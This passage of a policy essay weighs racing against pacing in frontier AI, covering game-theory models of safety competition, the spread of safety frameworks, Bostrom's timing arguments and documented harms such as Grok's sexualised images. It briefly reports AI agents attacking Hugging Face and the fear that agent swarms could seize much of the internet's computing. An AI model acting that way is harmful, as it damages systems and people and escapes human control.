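If B skips its safeguards, A earns 5 by skipping too and 1.5 + *v* by keeping them, so keeping them pays only if *v* is more than 3.5. If B keeps its safeguards, A earns 3 by keeping them too and 6.5 − *v* by skipping, which gives the same threshold. A firm that keeps its safeguards has to win enough business through safety to make up the 1.5 it loses to a faster rival and cover the cost of 2. This threshold is high, at 70% of the business the rival started with.

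Suppose *v* is 4. A firm that adopts safeguards alone earns 5.5 and leaves its rival with 2.5. The rival then adopts them too, and both earn 3. The race to the top has worked and made the public safer, but each firm earns 2 less than when neither had safeguards. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits everybody else, so they have good reason to resist the race. They might agree not to compete on safety, as the German carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust, or lobby against rules that would let customers compare the firms.

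Cheaper safeguards make the race easier to start. If they cost 0.5 instead of 2, the threshold falls from 3.5 to 2, so a developer may do more good by publishing a cheap safety technique than by adopting expensive safeguards as an example. Market growth would also help. If safeguards at both firms persuaded hesitant people to buy, and the market grew from 10 to more than 14, each firm would earn more than 5 after paying 2 for safeguards, so both would want the race.

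The example assumes that customers can see how safe each firm is. Customers soon notice a chatbot that invents facts or an agent that deletes their files, and their complaints give a developer a strong reason to fix the problem before its rival does. But they can't see how well a developer protects its models from theft, or what its contractors show to the people who screen its training data.

Customers must also value what they see. Rob Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too fast, while 2% think it is too slow. But people who want these rules can still choose the faster chatbot, because one person's subscription barely changes the danger to everyone else. So *v* could be small even though the public cares a great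 deal about safety.

The last requirement is that safety be hard to fake. If a firm could spend 0.5 on documents that made it look as safe as a firm with real safeguards, it would save 1.5 on the cost of safety and keep another 1.5 from customers who don't want to wait. Faking would then beat real safety by 3, whatever the value of *v*. The risk reports that developers publish face this danger. Mowshowitz finds many of them revealing, but doesn't know how anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it.

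### How safety frameworks spread

People usually cite safety frameworks as evidence that a race to the top can work. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta's came out in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic's, a long time in an industry that replaces its best models every few months.

The order fits imitation, but governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit began. A company copying Anthropic to win over customers or staff would be unlikely to have waited that long, so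 the promise to governments better explains Meta's decision. OpenAI had no such deadline in 2023, and its framework looks more like a response to Anthropic. However, METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting such policies in 2023, so OpenAI and Anthropic may both have taken the idea from METR.

Imitation and regulation can also work together. Under the Seoul promise, companies were to say which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model reached that point, much as Anthropic's policy did. Governments might not have known to ask for this if no company had tried it. Anthropic later supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. California's law made a voluntary practice mandatory for large frontier developers, including any that would not have copied it.

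The frameworks' contents spread as well, and not always upwards. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals followed a similar one from Anthropic.

### The pledges of September 2026

A quicker case of matching began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that AI companies should slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

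He proposed *pacing*, by which he meant giving safety work time to keep up without halting progress altogether. The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
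3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Within days Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

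OpenAI's pledge is better evidence of imitation than Meta's framework, because it took the same form as Anthropic's and no law or deadline required it. But OpenAI had just had to explain the industry's worst known incident, and it would have faced demands for outside scrutiny whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic's example probably influenced what OpenAI pledged more than its decision to make a pledge.

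OpenAI has since announced at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, and Anthropic has begun working with its own. Mowshowitz says neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Both did let outsiders in, which was new. Still, customers who hear that both companies have "embedded evaluators" can't easily tell which one gives its evaluators more access.

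Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a pact between developers to slow AI development could look like such an agreement. The risk is serious enough that three lawyers, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), wrote advice on reducing it in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. That support looked unlikely in September. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

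Others distrusted the proposal because of who made it. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was driving a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone. The conservative outlet The Blaze argued in *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) that large firms can absorb the cost of common standards more easily than newcomers can. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replied that the warnings about AI are sincere. Alexander wrote that AI company leaders gave them before they had companies, and that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. His reply answers the charge of bad faith but not The Blaze's objection, because a sincerely meant rule can still burden small companies more than large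 ones.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). A delay is a bigger sacrifice than a pledge and harder to fake, so it will better test the race to the top if rivals now have to decide whether to match it.

### Why the least careful developer matters

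Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition can make some developers safer, but objects that it doesn't make all of them safe enough. When one careless company can cause a disaster that affects everyone, the public's safety depends mostly on that company.

Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. If the four careful developers halve their risk, the total falls only to about 22%. If the fifth instead cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls to about 5%. A race to the top may therefore do little good if it mostly improves the companies that were already careful.

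This reasoning applies to dangers that spread beyond a developer's own operations, but it is weaker for working conditions. If one company starts providing counselling for the people who screen its training data, those people are better off even if no other company follows.

Adler concludes that the race to the top needs minimum standards, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called for both voluntary steps and government action that binds every company. By June he wanted mandatory outside testing, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. Adler's point therefore counts against people who think the race to the top is enough by itself, but not against Amodei.

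The most direct way to create a floor is to pass a law and punish companies that break it. In the two-firm example, if a firm that skips safeguards faces an expected penalty of *f*, safeguards are worthwhile whenever *v* + *f* is more than 3.5. If *v*, the part that comes from customers, is only 1, the expected penalty has to exceed 2.5. A regulator that catches one violation in four would then need fines of more than 10, the value of the entire market.

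Amodei's November essay outlines what such a law might contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the main elements: risk assessments, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can be stricter in most areas. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, and have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

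The example implies that firms will resist a minimum standard that costs them money, and critics say that Anthropic has done so. The campaigner Mikhail Samin alleges in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that the company lobbied against mandatory safety frameworks and mostly failed to support SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic did tell the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which is less than full support. A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker, though a company could sincerely want a minimum standard and still prefer one that it already meets.

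Any strong bill will also have trouble getting past the president. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. Wiblin thinks an AI safety law could get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but probably not enough to override a veto. He sees better chances for narrower measures with support in both parties, such as whistleblower protection and a duty to report incidents to Congress.

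Under liability rules, courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes by carelessness. This turns an externality into the company's own cost, and nobody has to specify in advance which safeguards it should use. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules and doesn't want companies to escape them just by complying with an AI law. He also thinks liability isn't enough on its own, and one reason to agree is that a large disaster can cause more damage than a company can pay for. If skipping safeguards creates a 1% chance of damage worth 1,000, the expected damage is 10. But a firm with assets of 50 can't pay more than 50, so it expects to lose only 0.5, far less than the safeguards cost. Victims may also struggle to prove which company's model was responsible.

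Audits make a minimum easier to enforce, though they don't set one. If inspections helped the regulator catch half of all violations instead of a quarter, the fine needed in the example would fall from 10 to 5. Audits could also help customers reward real safety, provided the auditors publish their findings and don't depend on the company for income. Mowshowitz points out that the main developers already test their models and let outsiders test them. He doubts that such tests, or audits, will have much effect unless someone can act on a bad result.

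Governments can also encourage safeguards through what they buy. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving electricity, which gave manufacturers a very large customer for them. In the example, suppose the government buys 4 of the 10 and normally splits its business equally. If it buys only from firms with safeguards, a firm that skips them while its rival keeps them loses 2, and other customers need to supply only another 1.5 to make safeguards worthwhile. A purchasing rule is weaker than a legal floor, because a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. A large buyer can also push for weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon did in early 2026 when it pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military uses of Claude.

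## Why judge by outcomes, and the case for speed

A government that buys AI can push developers towards stronger or weaker safeguards, depending on what it wants from the technology. The third premise of the argument against racing is that what matters about AI is how it affects people's rights, work and development. Few enthusiasts for scaling would deny this, but they would say that faster scaling is how people get good outcomes, and that critics forget what people lose when it is delayed.

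### Means and ends

Compute is valuable because developers can use it to make capable systems, and those systems are valuable for what they change in people's lives. A competition that ranks developers by compute or test scores therefore rewards the means. This does little harm when the means reliably lead to the end. Ambulance services, for example, can sensibly compete on response times because patients who get help sooner usually do better. But AI test scores are a poor guide to how useful a system will be in the world, so a developer can climb the rankings without helping anyone more.

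Chatham House warns that a state hurrying to win the AI race may sidestep ethical principles, or follow them only as a means of getting ahead. In the second case, the state has no reason to keep a principle that no longer helps it win.

Knowledge may be an exception. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and someone who loves mathematics may value a new proof even if it never changes anybody's life. That is a fair reason to widen the premise a little, but it doesn't make compute or test scores valuable in themselves, since the proof is what that person values.

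Suppose one country doubles its compute in three years and builds the world's best models, while wages stay flat and the press is no freer than before. Over the same period, a second country builds no leading models but introduces older systems in clinics, schools and small firms, and teaches people to use them. Patients get diagnoses sooner and wages rise. The first country is ahead in compute, capability and perhaps military strength, and the second is ahead in health and pay. Which one is ahead in AI depends on what the competition is for, though most people would probably rather live in the second.

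The second country's approach resembles one that the World Bank describes in its World Development Report 2026. Milinda Moragoda, a former Sri Lankan minister, summarises it in an NDTV opinion piece as "adopt, adapt and advance". A developing country can start with existing tools, fit them to its languages and institutions, and build the skills to go further.

If the comparison ran for longer, and the first country used its models to design a cancer drug in the sixth year, its people might end up healthier. The second country also relied on systems that others had built, and if every country waited for others to scale, there would be nothing to adopt. So the example shows that compute is a bad measure of success, but it doesn't show that countries are wrong to invest in it.

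### What people lose by waiting

The case for speed starts with the people who are dying now. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, a delay of a few years would mean many families lose someone the same way. Voters may not notice these deaths. El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* points out that harm from AI makes headlines, but nobody counts a drug that arrives three years late as a harm of regulation.

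Scaling has also helped to make AI cheaper. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A clinic or school that couldn't afford the technology in 2022 might have been able to two years later. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and competition on price also contributed, and they could keep lowering prices for a while even if frontier models stopped improving. But developers often use a large model to train a small, cheap one, so abilities first found only in expensive models can later become affordable.

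The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known paper on what humanity loses by delaying technological progress. It concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, should care much more about safety than speed. Bostrom argues that if humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every second of delay means that a vast number of people never get to live. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of 10 million years would waste less than 1% of the time available. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore do more good than avoiding that delay.

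That conclusion depends on counting future people. People alive today gain nothing from a cure that arrives in 10 million years, so the case for speed is strongest if we count only them.

### A break-even sum

Suppose that if advanced AI is delayed by a year, 100,000 people die because cures arrive later. The delay also gives researchers time to reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people. On average, the delay saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers that chance by 100,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 80,000. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 1,000, it saves 8 million lives on average and is easily worthwhile.

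The table shows how the answer changes with the harm done by delay. The last row covers the case in which advanced AI would prevent every death in the world, or 170,000 a day by Bostrom's figure.

| Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in the risk of extinction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 800 |
| 62 million | about 1 in 130 |

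Even in the last row, the delay only has to remove a risk of about 0.8%. Gan's model left out patients, but we can estimate how much they might matter. With safety research held at its usual 5% of compute, his common rule stretched development from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the rule would save about 5.5 billion lives on average, while the extra 51 months would cause at most about 260 million deaths. But if the initial danger were a hundred times smaller and the rule cut it in the same proportion, the rule would save only about 55 million lives and could cause more deaths than it prevented.

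The same calculation can include lost income. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of about $10 million per life, as American policymakers do. At that value, 100,000 lives are worth $1 trillion. If the year's delay also cost the world $1 trillion in income, the break-even point would double to 1 in 40,000.

Jones finds that, in most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk can be worthwhile even without counting the benefits to future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His result supports spending on safety, which isn't always the same as slowing down. If funding research could remove the same risk as a delay would, patients wouldn't have to wait.

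The sum depends on a delay making a disaster less likely, and it might not. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the delay cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The average effect is a cut of 1 in 50,000, which is just enough to justify losing 100,000 lives. At even odds, the average risk would not change and those lives would still be lost. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended.

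Much also depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks developers and governments can change the odds, so he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice". He hopes to gain an extra year or two, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, one extra year might do little by itself to reduce the risk.

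### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

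Suppose the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and the launch kills everyone with probability *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This startling number depends on the word "never". If waiting a few years could make the launch much safer, launching now at a risk of 90% would be foolish.

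Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait. In the simplest version, people die at a yearly rate of 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety research lowers the risk of disaster at a steady rate *r*. Waiting pays as long as the danger it removes is greater than the danger of dying of something else in the meantime. His formula implies that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

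(1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + *r*).

If the risk starts below this level, launching at once is the best choice in the model. The next table applies the formula to a starting risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

A short delay is best both when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

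These delays are too short because the model overstates how many people die in the near future. Its yearly death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die in the first year, while Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% a year. Using 0.8% in the formula raises the best delay in the second row from 8 months to about 11 years. This overcorrects somewhat, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay is still several years.

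Other assumptions also change the result. Bostrom finds that waiting becomes more attractive if people are reluctant to gamble with their lives, and less attractive if life after superintelligence would be much better. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational. It also warns that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

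Bostrom would move quickly towards a system that could become superintelligent and then pause briefly before deploying it, because he thinks researchers learn most from studying the actual system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) supports an earlier pause. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start of the most dangerous period raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 12%. The benefit shrinks as models become more dangerous to keep running, and after about 16 months a further pause adds risk. The disagreement depends on whether stronger models make safety research much more productive. If they do, a later pause could be worth more, even according to the paper.

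### The cost of falling behind

A country that slows down may also lose influence over the rules for AI. Nuclear weapons offer a precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 count as nuclear powers, so India, which first tested one in 1974, has never gained that status. If a few leading countries wrote the rules for AI, latecomers might have to accept terms that suited others. Moragoda notes that AI also affects military strength directly, by shortening the time between detecting a threat and responding to it.

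President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". According to Mint's *What's wrong with calling it an 'AI race'?*, a real race has a finish line, a large reward for crossing it first, and no way for later finishers to get the same reward. Mint thinks AI meets none of these conditions. The nuclear case suggests that Mint rejects the comparison a little too quickly. India did get the bomb, but not the privileges of the countries that got it earlier.

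The winner might also take everything if AI could improve itself so fast that nobody caught up. The leader's gains would have to grow faster than they spread to rivals. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* predicts a lead of only a month or two, because other developers would follow quickly. It offers no proof, and neither do those who expect permanent dominance.

Believing that the AI race will have a single winner can make it harder to stop. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two rivals choose whether to pause. Depending on the stakes and the gap between them, both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other won't. The leader may also pause while its rival tries to catch up. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer situations there are in which an agreement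 to pause makes sense for both.

How much a leader loses by slowing down also depends on whether its rivals can keep advancing without it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies tested their models for longer before release, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might not close. Limiting American companies' compute would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. This forecast is about an untried policy, but it casts doubt on the assumption that China catches up by a month for every month American companies delay.

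Most countries have no lead in AI to protect. The European Union gained the power to fine foreign developers without building the best models, because those developers want to sell to Europeans. Rushing can also delay AI development. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that a disaster could provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation.

### Outcomes that arrive late

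Judging AI by outcomes is slow. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that the big productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their factories around the motors. Anyone who judged electricity by its outcomes in 1900 would have called it a disappointment. An early verdict on AI could be unfair in the same way, especially if some workers lose their jobs years before better medicines arrive.

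It is also hard to know what caused an outcome. If wages rise after companies adopt AI, the cause may be a shortage of workers. A government can learn more by introducing a system in some hospitals a year before others and comparing them. Until results arrive, people can use test scores and adoption figures as provisional signs, as long as they later check whether those figures predicted the results. Electricity's slow start is a good reason for patience, but it doesn't show that test scores are a better measure of success. No one could have used the number of motors installed in 1900 to predict what would happen in the 1920s.

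### Rights as limits

Most development goals are totals, so a government meets a target for child mortality by reducing the number of deaths, whichever children survive. Rights limit what it may do to each person to meet that target. Suppose a health ministry could save 1,000 lives by training a diagnostic system on psychiatric records that it had promised to keep secret. Someone who only adds up welfare would weigh the patients' distress against the lives saved and go ahead, while someone who regards privacy as a right would first ask whether the ministry may use the records at all.

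Large benefits can justify limiting some rights but not others. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments may not torture or enslave anyone, even in an emergency. They may restrict freedom of expression, but only by law and only as far as necessary for aims such as public health, and they have to show that they had no milder option.

So under the third premise, rights violations can't count as just one more bad outcome to minimise. Otherwise the premise would allow a government to violate one person's rights whenever that prevented two violations elsewhere. It makes more sense to first rule out policies that violate rights, then compare the outcomes of the rest.

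Bostrom's surgery analogy also has a weakness concerning rights, because a patient agrees to the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban. But if each person has a right not to face such a danger, a majority can't give it up for the rest. Governments do impose tiny risks without asking each person, as when they let aircraft fly over houses, so the objection is strong against a 20% chance of killing everyone but weak against a chance of 1 in 80,000.

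Supporters of speed can also appeal to rights. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises rights to health and to the benefits of scientific progress, which give patients a claim on governments to support research. But these rights hardly entitle anyone to a treatment that doesn't exist yet if developing it would endanger everyone else.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and that most people would refuse his gamble if asked. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic worried that people would quote the calculation as a general argument for acceleration. The reply was that the interests of people alive today may be one part of a fuller moral view and are worth studying separately. That is a reasonable case for doing the calculation, but not for basing policy on it alone.

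### Who gains and who waits

A total can rise while some people lose badly. If AI makes 90 people $2,000 richer and 10 people $10,000 poorer, the group gains $80,000. Some of the gains could be used to compensate the ten and leave everyone better off, but a higher total doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay them. Speed can also affect who loses. *Data-centre slowdown* argues that companies earn money sooner by replacing workers than by redesigning jobs so that workers can do more, and that AI developers need revenue quickly to pay for their compute.

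Bostrom uses the same concern for the worst off to argue for going faster. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence, and many of them can't wait for better odds. If policy gives their interests extra weight, it should favour an earlier launch.

The case for speed works only if the benefits reach the people who need them. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but in 2003 very few of the Africans who needed it were getting it. Price and politics delayed treatment for those patients longer than most AI pauses now under discussion would. A faster agreement on cheap drugs would have helped them much more than a faster discovery.

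### Where speed and outcomes conflict

Much of the dispute comes from using "speed" for both how fast the best models improve and how fast people benefit from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could keep using today's chatbots and finding new uses for them. A hospital that uses an existing system to schedule its scans would lose nothing from such a pause. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, don't want governments to slow AI lightly, but they think managing the risks of automated AI research well could let capabilities advance faster and spread more widely than they do today.

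The conflict is real in other uses. An employer that starts screening job applicants with AI before checking it for discrimination saves time by exposing applicants to possible discrimination. A developer that releases a model with strong hacking skills before testing its safeguards puts strangers at risk. But a pause harms patients whose treatment depends on a better model than any built so far.

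How much a pause harms patients depends on what else delays treatment. Bostrom himself doubts that AI on the verge of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines must go through long trials and then reach people around the world. A fixed eight-year wait for trials wouldn't reduce the harm of a pause, since a drug discovered a year later would still arrive a year later. But a pause would do less harm if drugs were already queuing for trials. If hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and laboratories already propose 200, a better model may improve the choice of drugs, but patients would probably gain more if hospitals could run more trials.

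## What the evidence shows on rights, work and development

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, and researchers have begun to measure how it affects their rights, jobs and living standards. They have documented serious harm and some benefits, though the cures that future models might discover are still a forecast. It is harder to say how much of the documented harm or benefit comes from the race to scale AI.

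### What companies owe the people they affect

The usual standard for companies is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). They create no new legal obligations, but the UN Human Rights Council has endorsed them. Under the principles, governments must protect people from abuses by companies. Companies should avoid violating rights and deal with any harm they are involved in, even where local law doesn't require it. They should look for possible harm before launching a product and consult the people it might affect. They can't make up for violating someone's rights by doing good elsewhere.

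The principles make no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. They do treat uneven standards as a problem, and call on governments to even them out by raising the performance of companies that lag behind. Competitive pressure therefore doesn't make a violation less serious, but knowing that it was the cause helps in choosing a remedy.

### Grok's sexualised images

Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is also available inside his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X's users got a feature that could alter photos of real people, including by undressing them or putting them in sexual poses. The Independent reports that the company limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

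The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The New York Times (2026) estimated more cautiously that at least 1.8 million, or 41% of the posts it reviewed, were sexualised images of women. The research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly.

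These counts use different definitions, and none shows how many of the people pictured had consented. The figure for children rests on about 100 images, or 0.5% of the sample, so chance alone could easily have moved it by a fifth in either direction. But even a much lower figure would mean thousands of sexualised images of children in under two weeks.

xAI and X seem to have skipped the step of looking for harm before launch. X's three annual risk reports under EU law never assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The company can't easily claim that nobody saw the problem coming, either. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation based on former employees and internal documents, report that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools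 could produce illegal images.

The same investigation gives the best evidence that rivalry played a part. Grok had long ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, which bothered Musk. From spring 2025 he pressed xAI to make it more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. xAI loosened its limits on sexual material. For most of that year it had only two or three people working to prevent major harms, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. In the first 19 days of January, Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher than in the same part of December.

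However, xAI's rivals faced much the same competition and mostly kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that such limits were weakening across the industry as companies tried to show user growth. So competition gave xAI a motive, but it can't be the whole explanation, and a company without rivals might also have wanted people to spend more time with its chatbot. The rise in downloads doesn't prove that the images were good for business, because Musk was promoting a new model at the time and the scandal brought Grok a lot of attention.

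The Grok case fits the race at others' expense better than the self-defeating race. The women and children in the pictures bore most of the harm, and many of them may never have used Grok. xAI later advertised for more safety staff, but only after the scandal had hurt the company too.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a product test by a group that advises parents, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks among other failings. The British regulator Ofcom reacted quickly at first. By its own account in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), it contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. But when The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) appeared in mid-October, Ofcom still hadn't announced a decision on Grok, and a company can gain many users in those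 nine months.

### Surveillance on a rented cloud

Governments also use AI to violate rights, often with technology they buy from companies. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and found evidence for parts of the report. In September it cut the unit off from some of its cloud storage and AI services.

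Microsoft's response was roughly in line with the United Nations principles, under which a company whose customer violates rights should use whatever influence it has over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if that doesn't work. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the arrangement, and the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. If they were right, competition among cloud companies limited what Microsoft's refusal could achieve.

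The race to scale AI didn't create this surveillance. The Guardian reports that the system was already running in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and an army's desire to listen to a whole population doesn't depend on competition between AI developers. Better models make such an archive more useful, because software can search and summarise far more calls than analysts could listen to. This effect comes from the models' capability, so a single careful developer would also produce it by selling the same capability to the same army.

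AI can also help people defend their rights. In a field study published in 2024, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave AI tools to American legal aid workers, who help people too poor to hire a lawyer. About 90% said they got more done. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show that more tenants kept their homes. The tools were ordinary chatbots of the time, so the reported gains didn't depend on further scaling of AI.

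### The people who train and moderate AI

The International Labour Organization's basic standards for work include the right to organise and, since 2022, a safe and healthy workplace. *Data labellers* produce and grade the examples that models learn from, and *content moderators* decide what may appear on a website. Both jobs can involve looking at disturbing material all day.

TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work. The labels helped train a filter to catch what ChatGPT shouldn't say, so the work that protected users harmed the workers. Making a model safer can therefore worsen working conditions, and a developer that trains a more thorough filter may expose more people to the material. The project began in November 2021,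 a year before ChatGPT's release greatly intensified the race, which suggests that the low pay had other causes. The most obvious is that companies can send this work to countries where wages are low and many people need jobs.

Reviewing disturbing material can cause severe psychological harm. In 2024 a Kenyan psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, assessed 144 people who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor, and diagnosed 81% of them with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered for the assessment as part of a lawsuit against Meta and its contractors, so the share among all moderators may well be lower. They were also screening posts on a social network rather than training AI, and their diagnoses don't show whether an AI race makes such harm worse.

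Data workers in rich countries also face poor conditions. In 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity published a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. A union survey probably attracts people with complaints, but the pay figures are plausible for this kind of contract work.

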